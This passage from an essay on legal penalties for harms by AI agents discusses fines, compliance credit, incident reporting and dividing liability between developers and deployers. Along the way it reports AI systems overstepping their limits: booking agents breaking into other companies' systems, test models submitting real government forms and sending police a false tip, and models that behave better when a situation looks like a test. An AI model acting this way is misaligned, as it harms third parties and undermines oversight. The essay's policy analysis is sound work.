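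The best evidence on inspections comes from California, whose workplace-safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

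Random selection avoids the problem that regulators usually target the worst companies. But an inspector points out hazards, may impose a fine, and reminds managers that somebody might come back, and the study can't separate the effects of each. It also covered only single-site firms in one state and didn't measure whether the threat of an inspection made other workplaces safer.

Injuries had been costing the employers money, which gave them another reason to improve. When a deployer's agent stops breaking into other companies' systems, the deployer saves only the fines and damages it avoids. An inspection alone might therefore change a deployer's conduct less than it changed the employers'.

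Agents are also harder to inspect than factories. An inspector can see that a machine lacks a guardrail, but might not learn much from testing a model that behaves better when a situation looks like a test. An inspector can more easily check whether a deployer keeps logs, what its agent can access, and whether somebody reads the approval requests. Inspecting deployers is therefore probably more useful than inspecting developers, although an inspector could also check whether a developer monitors its own tests.

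Without such checks, a regulator should expect to miss most incidents. Even among large listed companies, which have auditors, only about a third of frauds are detected, according to a study that Admati and colleagues cite.

### Publicity

In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common policy of sending a press release about a workplace's safety violations to local newspapers and the trade press when its fines reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. One release, about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, described missing guardrails and unsuitable wiring, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

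OSHA publicises a $41,000 fine but not a $39,000 one, though the workplaces that receive them are much alike. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. After a press release, compliance at other nearby facilities improved by 73%, according to Duke University's summary, and those facilities had fewer injuries. Since the fines on either side of the cutoff were almost the same, their size can't explain the difference.

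Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. In a 2017 draft, Johnson put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate is sensitive to the method used. By either estimate, a press release costs far less than the inspections needed to match its effect.

This study is more relevant to AI agents than the one on paper mills, because OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. But publicity works only if somebody acts on it. In the 2017 draft, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, presumably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions.

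Investors can have the same influence on a company that falsifies its accounts. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American firms that faced enforcement actions for this between 1978 and 2002. The legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm. For every dollar of inflated market value, a firm lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus another $3.08. Legal penalties accounted for only $0.36 of the $3.08, and about $2.71 was lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would now deal with the firm on worse terms.

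The reputational loss is what remains of the fall in market value after subtracting the other two parts, so an error in either would affect it. But it is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, so a moderate error wouldn't change the conclusion.

Polluters, unlike companies that publish false accounts, seem to lose little through damage to their reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so the penalties account for most of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, got a similar result with newer data. The likely reason for the difference is that false accounts hurt the investors a company depends on, whereas pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the company.

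A booking agent's break-ins are more like pollution because they harm strangers. The deployer's customers may even benefit, as Andrew did when he moved up the waiting list. They would have more reason to leave if the agent leaked their data or wasted their money. So a regulator can rely partly on publicity when an agent harms the people who use it, but needs substantial fines when it harms others.

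Fines on deployers could also damage a developer's reputation. A company that has paid several fines for its agent's break-ins has good reason to rent a different model, and will be more likely to switch if regulators publish which model the agent used.

### Companies that offend again

Large companies are fined again and again, which casts doubt on whether fines deter them. *The Cost of Doing Business* (Lund and Sarin, 2020) begins with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility. One of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010, killing eight people. In 2017, after a jury had convicted the company of several felonies, a court fined it $3 million, the statutory maximum. Less than two years later, its power lines started a wildfire that killed 86 people.

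A $3 million fine was trivial for a company of PG&E's size, but in 2015 California's utilities regulator had already imposed $1.6 billion in penalties over the explosion. The low maximum fine therefore can't explain the wildfire on its own, and the case shows that even a very large penalty may not fix a badly run company.

*Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the published version of Lund and Sarin's article, covers public companies that American prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. Companies prosecuted more than once were much larger than the others. Their fines were twice as large on average, but smaller relative to revenue and market value. *Sanctioning corporate crime* examined the 50 American companies with the highest revenue from 2016 to 2020. It found that all 50 were repeat offenders, with about 12 violations a year per company.

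These findings fit the idea that big companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, but they don't establish it, because a company with hundreds of thousands of employees also has many more opportunities to break a rule than a small one. PYMNTS's *Antitrust Recidivism* (2026) argues that people often mislabel American antitrust cases as repeat offending, and that true reoffending is rare.

The same problem will arise with AI. A developer whose model carries out a billion tasks a year will have repeated incidents even if the model is very safe. If the law raises the fine with every incident, it will punish that developer for having a widely used model. Regulators should instead look at incidents per million tasks, and at whether the developer had an earlier chance to fix the fault.

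It may also be a mistake to save fines for repeat offenders. Shimshack and Ward (2019) found that an additional sanction for water pollution deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at companies that seldom offend. Regulators seldom have to carry out the threat against these companies, so they get more compliance for each penalty they impose, even though the companies are no more sensitive to the threat. Letting every deployer off with a warning the first time would give up this advantage.

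### Shareholders pay, managers decide

When a listed company pays a fine, its shareholders bear most of the cost, including some who bought their shares after the offence. The managers responsible may own few shares or have moved to another company. A shareholder with a small stake has little reason to investigate how the company supervises its agents, which weakens the theory that fines lead shareholders to demand better controls. Lund and Sarin note that a company's share price usually recovers quickly after prosecutors file charges and tends to rise when the fine is announced, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

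A fined company can penalise its employees in turn by cutting their bonuses or dismissing them. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue that the state has reason to punish employees as well, mainly because an employer's power to punish is limited. Suppose an engineer skips a safety test to meet a deadline, hoping for a promotion. The worst the employer can usually do is dismiss the engineer, who may find another job within weeks. The state can add penalties that the employer can't, such as prison.

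Polinsky and Shavell considered a company that wants its employees to take more care, while Admati and colleagues consider one that doesn't. In their model, the company sets a manager's pay to maximise profit after fines. If misconduct is still profitable after fines, the company will reward it. If the state fines the manager, the company can raise the manager's pay or reimburse the fine.

In the invented example, a fine of only $50,000 leaves the deployer $25,000 a year better off without the approval step. If the law also fined the responsible manager $5,000 for each detected break-in, the manager could expect to pay $7,500 more a year without the step, because skipping it means six more break-ins, each with a one-in-four chance of detection. The company could raise the manager's salary by $10,000 a year, and both would still be better off without the step.

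If the manager's fine is $20,000, the manager can expect to pay an extra $30,000 a year. This is more than the $25,000 the company gains, so introducing the step is cheaper. As long as the company can compensate the manager, fining the manager has much the same effect as raising the company's own fine by that amount.

Legislators can forbid companies to reimburse or insure such fines, but they can hardly stop a company from offsetting them with higher pay. A prison sentence or a ban from the industry is harder to compensate for. The model is only a warning, though, because it assumes that enforcement is too weak and that the company is willing to pay for misconduct. Many companies break rules through carelessness, and their boards would be glad to prevent it.

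### Penalties for executives

American prosecutors have rarely tried to punish individuals on a large scale. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* cites figures from the law professor Brandon Garrett on settlements from 2001 to 2014 in which prosecutors agreed to defer charges against a company or not to bring them. Prosecutors also charged individuals in only 34% of these cases, and most of those charged were low-level employees. Of the 414 people charged, 30.9% were sentenced to prison.

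Managers who falsify accounts fare worse. In a companion study, *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people the authorities had identified as responsible. By the end of the enforcement process, 93% had lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges. Everyone in the sample had offended despite the risk of these consequences, so the study can't show how many others that risk deterred.

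Better evidence that personal liability changes decisions comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose than those who married before. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, found that banks whose managers had married after the change took more risks, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

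It was easy to tell who ran a small bank, but hundreds of people influence how a large developer's model behaves, and the person who approves its release may know nothing about the fault that later causes harm. If executives are liable only for what they knew, they also have a reason not to ask about faults. A legislature could address both problems by requiring each developer to name an executive who must ensure that warnings reach the people able to act on them. OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack did not reach those people. A deployer could similarly name whoever controls its agents' permissions.

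Personal penalties can also make executives too cautious, because an executive bears the whole penalty for a bad release but gets only a small part of the benefit of a good one. Such penalties seem most suitable for lying to regulators, hiding incidents and ignoring clear warnings, since the public loses nothing if executives avoid these entirely.

### Fixed caps and the revenue of AI companies

Two American states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models, and both set low maximum penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version New York's legislature first passed allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

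OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). At that rate, together they take in $1 million about every five minutes and $3 million about every 16 minutes.

A small fine can still have an effect, as it did on the paper mills, and a developer might worry about the publicity. But the right fine depends on the harm and the chance of detection, so a cap is better judged against those than against revenue. The table applies this rule to three incidents. It compares the fine needed with two caps, $1 million and 3% of annual revenue, for a developer with revenue of $50 billion and a deployer with revenue of $2 million.

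| Harm | Chance of detection | Fine needed | $1 million cap | 3% cap, developer ($1.5 billion) | 3% cap, deployer ($60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 4 | $200,000 | High enough | High enough | Too low |
| $5 million | 1 in 4 | $20 million | Too low | High enough | Too low |
| $500 million | 1 in 2 | $1 billion | Too low | High enough | Too low |

A cap of $1 million per violation would therefore be adequate for the booking agent's ordinary break-ins, even though it is tiny compared with a developer's revenue, because each break-in would count separately. The cap is too low for rare and serious incidents, which these two laws mainly address.

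Both laws, however, penalise failures such as not publishing a safety framework or not reporting a serious incident, rather than an agent's break-in itself. The cap is a particular problem for the duty to report. Suppose an incident carries a $20 million fine, and a developer that hides it has a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the extra penalty for concealment is $1 million, hiding the incident costs $5.25 million on average, far less than reporting it. The penalty for concealment would have to be more than $60 million for reporting to be cheaper.

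### Fines based on turnover

European laws more often cap fines at a share of a company's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain caps fines for breaches of consumer law at 10% of revenue, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $5 billion.

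Such a maximum rises with the company's revenue. This is a great advantage in AI, where revenue is growing so fast that a fixed sum may seem severe when a legislature votes on it and be trivial a few years later.

But turnover is better for setting the maximum fine than the fine itself. If the fine for every break-in were 1% of turnover, a developer with turnover of $50 billion would pay $500 million for a break-in that did $50,000 of harm. A competitor with turnover of $500 million would pay $5 million for the same harm. Both amounts are far too high, and the larger company might stop offering agents. European regulators usually stay well below the maximum. The largest fine under the EU's data-protection law, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's annual turnover, while the law allows up to 4%.

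Turnover can also be a poor measure of the harm a company could do. The developer of a free open-weight model may have almost no turnover. A large company could run its agents through a subsidiary with very little turnover, but the law can address this by counting the turnover of the whole group.

As the table shows, a percentage cap is too low for small deployers even when the harm is only $50,000. The AI Act makes this worse by applying the lower of its two limits to small companies instead of the higher, so a deployer with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. This protects start-ups from ruin but gives them less reason than a large competitor to restrict their agents. Allowing the higher limit would give deployers with substantial assets more reason to do so, but wouldn't help with those that couldn't pay.

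Another possibility is to tie the maximum to the harm. American federal law already allows a criminal fine of up to twice the gain or loss from an offence. Prosecutors sought up to $562 million from PG&E under this rule but dropped the request while the jury was deliberating, which is why the fine was so small. Proving the loss can make a trial much longer. The rule is also useless for a near miss, such as Mythos 5's attempt to compromise a real software project, because there is no loss to double. A legislature that wants to penalise near misses will need a maximum based on turnover, or a much larger fixed sum than California and New York have chosen.

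## Giving credit for compliance programmes

Most legal systems let a company pay less than the maximum fine, or nothing, if it made a serious effort to prevent the offence. The usual evidence of that effort is a compliance programme, meaning the company's own system for preventing, detecting and reporting violations. As part of its programme, a company that runs AI agents might keep logs, have an employee approve risky actions and report any break-ins. Without a discount for these measures, a large fine can discourage a company from finding out what its agents are doing.

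### Monitoring that produces evidence

Corporate criminal liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees, a problem the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters some offences, but it also uncovers evidence of the offences it fails to deter, and the company has to pay for those under respondeat superior. If this added liability is larger than the savings from deterrence, the company saves money by not monitoring.

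Suppose one of the deployers in the invented example never reads its agent's logs. With ten break-ins a year, a 25% chance of detection and a $200,000 fine for each one detected, it pays an average of $500,000 a year. It could hire someone to read the logs and tighten the agent's permissions after each incident, which would cut the break-ins to six. But investigators can demand the findings and employees can leak them, so the chance of detection would rise to 75%. The deployer would then pay an average of $900,000 a year (6 × 75% × $200,000). Monitoring would prevent $200,000 of harm a year but add $400,000 to the deployer's fines.

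Doubling the fine would only double that extra cost. The deployer needs a lower fine if it monitors than if it doesn't.

| Discount for monitoring | Fine | Average fines per year | Saved by monitoring, before its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $900,000 | −$400,000 |
| 44% | $111,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 67% | $67,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

Monitoring saves money only if the discount is more than 44%, before counting the wages of whoever reads the logs. If those wages were $100,000 a year, the discount would have to exceed 56%.

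Becker's rule suggests that when the chance of detection triples, the fine should fall by two-thirds. Monitoring then saves the deployer $200,000, which equals the harm it prevents. With a full exemption, the deployer would monitor but would have no financial reason to do anything about the other six break-ins.

Arlen was writing about employees, who behave better if they expect to get caught. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so monitoring prevents break-ins only if the software blocks a bad action in time or somebody changes the agent's set-up afterwards. Keeping a log that nobody reads produces the same evidence without preventing any break-ins.

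### Graded penalties

Arlen and Reinier Kraakman proposed a solution in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A company would always pay something for an offence, so it would still have a reason to prevent offences and limit risky business. It would pay much more if it had also failed to monitor, report what it found or cooperate with investigators.

The duty to report needs its own penalty because a company can start monitoring in good faith and then decide to hide what it finds. Suppose the deployer discovers a break-in and can bring the chance of detection back down to one in four by deleting the log. Reporting costs it $67,000 for certain, while hiding the break-in costs it, on average, a quarter of the fine for doing so. That fine therefore has to be more than about $267,000 for reporting to be cheaper. A workable scale might be $67,000 for a break-in that the deployer found and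 reported, $200,000 for one it never looked for, and $300,000 for one it hid.

Whistleblowers make it riskier to hide misconduct. The US Justice Department's fraud division plans a programme to encourage tips about business fraud, as Appel reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (2026). If a similar programme for agents raised the chance of detecting a hidden break-in to one in two, a fine of just over $133,000 would make reporting the break-in cheaper than hiding it.

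The US Environmental Protection Agency has used a scale like this since the 1990s. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid all of the punitive part of the penalty. If it found the violation some other way, it can still avoid 75% of that part. In both cases, the agency can take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. For the booking deployer, this might be the $100,000 a year it saved by having no approval step.

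### Discounts in American law

US federal judges have had a formula for crediting compliance programmes since 1991, when the US Sentencing Commission's guidelines for organisations took effect. The judge starts from a base fine, which is often the gain or loss from the offence, and multiplies it by a number that depends on a "culpability score". A company starts with five points. An effective programme takes off three, and prompt self-reporting with full cooperation takes off another five.

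| Company's conduct | Score | Base fine multiplied by | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 5 | 1 to 2 | None |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 60% |
| Effective programme, self-reporting and cooperation | −3 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 90–95% |

In the example, the 60% discount would make monitoring pay for itself, as long as the monitoring cost less than $140,000 a year. But a company loses the programme credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence it knows about, and it usually loses the credit if senior managers took part in the offence.

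Hardly any company has received credit for its compliance programme. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that judges had sentenced 4,946 organisations since the 1992 fiscal year. Only 11 of them had earned the credit for an effective programme, and nearly 90% had no programme at all. Prosecutors often drop or settle cases against companies with good programmes, and those cases never reach a sentencing judge, so these figures don't show that programmes fail. But judges have given the credit only about once every three years, so a manager deciding whether to pay for monitoring can hardly count on it.

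The prosecutor's decision therefore matters more. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first issued in 2017, tells prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. In September 2024 the department added questions about AI, such as whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, whether people check the AI's decisions, and how quickly the company can correct them.

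Prosecutors can give a company credit for a compliance programme even when it failed to prevent misconduct. In 2012 they declined to charge Morgan Stanley over Garth Peterson, a manager in China who had evaded the bank's controls to enrich himself and a Chinese official. They noted that the bank had trained him on anti-bribery law seven times and reminded him to obey it at least 35 times. These figures measure the bank's effort, which did not stop Peterson. The number of reminders would be weaker evidence of effort with an AI agent, because a deployer could put 35 of them in a system prompt in a few minutes.

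On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the department calls "super intelligence". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that technical permissions and instructions to follow the law do not by themselves show that a programme is effective. Prosecutors may credit a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, and it counts strongly in the programme's favour if the company detected the misconduct early, fixed the problem and reported itself. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, which tools they use to track risks and how managers learn of incidents.

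The guidance creates no new duties, though, and under it unplanned behaviour by an AI is not enough for criminal liability. Smalley reports that prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. This makes Arlen's problem worse, because a deployer that does no monitoring may pay nothing if criminal liability depends on what the company knew. In the invented example, such a deployer still expected to pay $500,000 a year. If it expects to pay nothing, no discount can make monitoring the cheaper choice.

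Wilful blindness covers only part of this gap. Under the US Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a party must believe there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A company that never thought about its logs doesn't meet that test. Credit for monitoring therefore works best alongside a penalty that doesn't depend on what the company knew, or a separate duty to keep and read the logs.

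### Failure to prevent in Britain

British law uses a complete defence instead of a discount. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a firm commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, in force since September 2025, with a defence of reasonable procedures. The fraud offence covers only large organisations, which meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

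Neither offence would cover the booking agent's conduct, because both require a person to have committed the bribery or fraud, and hacking is not on the list of fraud offences. But lawmakers could easily copy the design, and the Australian government is considering something like it. A law could make a deployer liable for its agent's break-ins unless the deployer proved that it had reasonable procedures. The deployer would then have a strong reason to keep logs, because without them it would have little evidence to meet its burden of proof.

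The drawback is that the defence, like a negligence rule, is all or nothing. A deployer whose procedures fall slightly short of what a court considers reasonable receives the full penalty.

A company that reports itself can still be convicted. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, was the first business to argue the bribery defence before a jury. It had discovered in an internal investigation that its former managing director had arranged bribes, and told the police. Skansen argued that a firm of its size didn't need elaborate procedures, but the jury convicted it in 2018. The judge imposed no penalty because the company was dormant by then and had no assets. A graded system would reduce the fine for a company that reported itself, even if its procedures were inadequate.

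### Whether programmes reduce violations

The discounts are based on the assumption that compliance programmes work, and the evidence for this is fairly weak. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared the ethics programmes of 108 large American companies with their records of workplace-safety violations. Companies whose programmes had more of the features in the sentencing guidelines did not have fewer violations. This may be a slightly unfair test, because a code of ethics isn't mainly about workplace safety, and a company with a bad record may set up a programme in response.

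For *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law. Businesses with more formal systems managed compliance somewhat better in practice, but managers' commitment and the resources they provided seemed to matter at least as much. The businesses reported on their own conduct, so the true effect may be smaller.

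Kimberly Krawiec offered an explanation for such results in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Courts and regulators can easily see whether a company has a code of conduct or a training schedule, but not whether either has any effect. If the law rewards companies for having them, a company can get the reward simply by buying them, and an industry of lawyers and consultants sells them.

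Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School has tried to measure whether the parts of compliance programmes work. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018), which he wrote with Hui Chen, a former compliance adviser to the Justice Department, criticises companies for counting how many employees finish a course instead of checking what they learned. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he sent inquiries to the misconduct hotlines of nearly 250 companies. About a fifth had faults that would have hindered a real report, and a prosecutor who checked only that a hotline existed would have missed them.

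Hotlines that employees actually use look more promising. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports at American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. In a 2018 summary, they reported that companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% smaller settlements over three years. Good management may explain both the busier hotlines and the fewer lawsuits, but the results suggest that a large number of reports is no reason to think badly of a company.

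Better evidence may be slow to arrive. Garrett and Mitchell (2020) argue in *Testing Compliance* that companies have little reason to study their own programmes, since a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a bad result against them. Arlen described the same disincentive for companies to look for misconduct, and here it applies to testing whether their programmes work.

Given this evidence, regulators should give most of the credit for finding and reporting incidents and much less for having a programme. A self-report is hard to fake, and it is useful to the authorities whether or not the programme behind it prevents misconduct.

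### A programme for AI agents

A compliance programme for AI agents is easier to test than an ethics course, because a regulator can run much of it and see what happens.

| Part of the programme | Deployer | Developer | How a regulator could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Restrict the agent to listed systems and withhold tools it doesn't need | Keep test models off the internet | Try to reach a forbidden system from the agent's own environment |
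| Logs | Record every action where the agent can't edit the record | Record its own agents' reasoning and signs of misuse by customers | Take a break-in that a victim reported and ask for the record of it |
| Approval steps | Have a person approve payments, cancellations and access to new systems | Give someone outside the product team the power to delay a release | Plant harmful requests and count how many the reviewer rejects |
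| Incident reports | Tell the victim, the authorities and the developer | Collect customers' reports and fix faults in the model | Compare the company's reports with complaints from outsiders |
| Tests before release | Try the agent on its real tasks, and again after each change of model | Test how the model behaves when a task is blocked or impossible | Run new tests that the company hasn't seen |

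Someone has to check that permission limits work in practice. A deployer may have a "no internet access" policy that doesn't actually block access, as Anthropic's evaluation partner did.

Planted requests are the equivalent of Soltes's calls to hotlines. If a regulator slips 20 harmful requests into a reviewer's queue, a reviewer who catches only half of such requests on average has about a 2% chance of catching 15 or more. A score of 15 is good evidence that the reviewer catches more than half. Approval records can also help identify careless reviewers. An employee who approves 400 requests an hour spends nine seconds on each, and one who has never rejected a request is probably not reading them.

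A regulator can give credit for running demanding tests before release and disclosing the bad results, rather than for the test scores, which are as poor a basis for credit as they are for fines.

Counting incidents can also mislead. In the example, the deployer that monitors has six break-ins a year, of which four or five come to light, while the deployer that doesn't monitor has ten, of which two or three come to light. A regulator that compared only the known incidents would conclude that the better deployer was nearly twice as bad. Asking who found each incident first is more useful. By this measure, OpenAI's monitoring did badly in the Hugging Face attack, which the victim disclosed first.

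Small deployers are a problem for any such scheme. A company with one booking agent can't employ a reviewer and a compliance officer, and British law allows for this by limiting the fraud offence to large organisations. Software may reduce the cost. If a developer's or supplier's standard product came with protected logs and an approval step for cancellations, even someone like Andrew would have a basic programme by default.

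### Reporting incidents to the government

In autumn 2026, the US government tried both threats and leniency to get AI companies to report incidents. In late September, Anthropic discovered that models it was testing had used outside systems without permission. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted the real form on the State Department's website (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

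Anthropic told the government on 8 and 9 October. On the 9th, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, responded by demanding that all AI companies immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, named no penalty for a company that stayed silent. The task force also described the conduct at Anthropic as "fraudulent". A rival that had never examined its own tests would have had nothing to disclose and would have escaped that criticism.

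Hoefer writes that within days the task force had put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Until such a process is binding, companies mostly decide for themselves what to report, when and how, as Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). State laws fill only a small part of the gap. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical incident, but it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so false visa applications probably wouldn't qualify.

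The task force then changed its approach. At a meeting on 12 November, it urged federal agencies to encourage reports by limiting companies' regulatory liability for cyber-security incidents for at least 12 months, according to an unnamed official quoted in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The official said the old standards for taking action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

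Arlen's argument supports this change on two conditions. The limit should apply only to incidents that a company reports promptly, because a limit that also covered hidden incidents would give companies no reason to report. Companies must also be worse off if they hide an incident than if they report it, which requires the penalty that the October demand lacked.

A promise from federal agencies also doesn't bind anyone else. California's attorney general has used OpenAI's admissions to his investigators in his complaint against the company, and a state prosecutor or a victim could use a federal report in the same way. Congress could fix this by keeping the reports out of court while letting plaintiffs prove an incident with other evidence.

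American pilots have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator learns of the violation some other way. The arrangement doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA can't punish pilots, so they have little reason to fear reporting to it.

Pilots, however, could die from their own mistakes, so they will try to fly safely with or without a fine. But a developer loses little when its test model sends a false tip to the police. A reduced fine would therefore be better than complete forgiveness for AI companies, except perhaps for near misses that harmed nobody.

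### Safe harbours for AI companies

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions beforehand. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) analyses two proposals. Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would license private organisations to audit and certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them. In return, developers would have to publish detailed documentation, including known failures. The professional would be responsible for the result.

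The RISE Act makes sense where a professional reads the AI's advice before acting on it, but less so where an agent acts before a professional can review its decision. If an agent changes a prescription, the patient may take the drug before a doctor learns of the change.

A different weakness of SB 813 is that the certifiers would depend on developers for business, so they might compete by being lenient. Haykel doubts that the attorney general would have the technical knowledge to notice. Audits could also go out of date within months. The White House's plan carries a similar risk because, as Daws reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), it may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

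An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this worry is justified and that legislators can address it. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. A safe harbour for AI developers could copy all three rules, although a second auditor can repeat a smoke measurement more easily than an assessment of a model.

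Texas already has a narrower safe harbour. Under its AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing or internal review and follows a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from NIST. This addresses Arlen's problem, because a company's tests can no longer count against it. But the law mostly forbids building or using AI with intent to cause certain harms, so it mostly doesn't cover agents that do something nobody intended.

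Haykel also suggests three ways to limit the protection. A law could restrict it to one setting, as the RISE Act does, cap a certified developer's damages, or protect the developer only against claims from the businesses and users that chose its product. A cap would weaken deterrence most in the worst cases, where the public most needs it. The last option seems best for AI agents, because a company that rents a model can negotiate terms or choose another supplier, while the stranger on the gym's waiting list never agreed to anything and would keep the right to sue.

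## Dividing a penalty between deployer and developer

In the booking example, the deployers and the developer can each prevent some of the break-ins, and a legislature can fine both. The approval step costs each of the 1,000 deployers $100,000 a year and stops 60% of its agent's break-ins. Suppose retraining the model now costs the developer $20 million a year, slightly less than before, and still halves the break-ins for every deployer. The fine is still $200,000 and the chance of detection is still one in four, so the liable company pays an average of $50,000 per break-in, which equals the harm.

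### The cheapest combination

| Precautions | Break-ins per year | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,000 | $500m | $0 | $500m |
| Approval step only | 4,000 | $200m | $100m | $300m |
| Retraining only | 5,000 | $250m | $20m | $270m |
| Both | 2,000 | $100m | $120m | $220m |

The totals leave out fines, which move money to the state without using anything up.

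Using both precautions has the lowest total cost. With the retrained model, each deployer still has five break-ins a year, and the approval step prevents three of them, avoiding $150,000 of harm at a cost of $100,000. This assumes the reviewer catches the same share of break-ins as before, but retraining might remove the crude ones and leave those that are harder to spot. The approval step would be worth its cost only if the reviewer still caught at least two in five.

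### What each rule achieves

Suppose the companies can't make deals with each other about safety, so each compares only its own costs with its own fines. The last column of the table shows what happens if half the deployers have only $60,000 each.

| Whom the law fines | Precautions that result | Average fines per year | Harm plus precautions | If half the deployers have only $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
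| Deployers, in full | Approval step | $200m | $300m | $400m |
| Developer, in full | Retraining | $250m | $270m | $270m |
| Both, half each | Retraining | $250m | $270m | $270m |
| Both, in full | Both | $200m | $220m | $245m |
| Only companies that omitted their precaution | Both | $0 | $220m | $245m |

An even split does no better than fining the developer alone, because each company bears the full cost of its own precaution but gets only half of the benefit. Each company pays an average of $25,000 per break-in. The developer retrains the agent regardless of what the deployers do, since this saves it at least $50 million a year. But after the retraining, the approval step saves a deployer only $75,000 (three break-ins at $25,000 each), so the deployer won't spend $100,000 on it.

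Both companies take their precautions under an uneven split in which the deployer pays between two-thirds and four-fifths of each fine. But a regulator would have to know both companies' costs to find this range, and sometimes no split works. For example, if the approval step cost $130,000, it would still be worth taking, but the deployer would have to pay at least 87% of the fine and the developer at least 20%.

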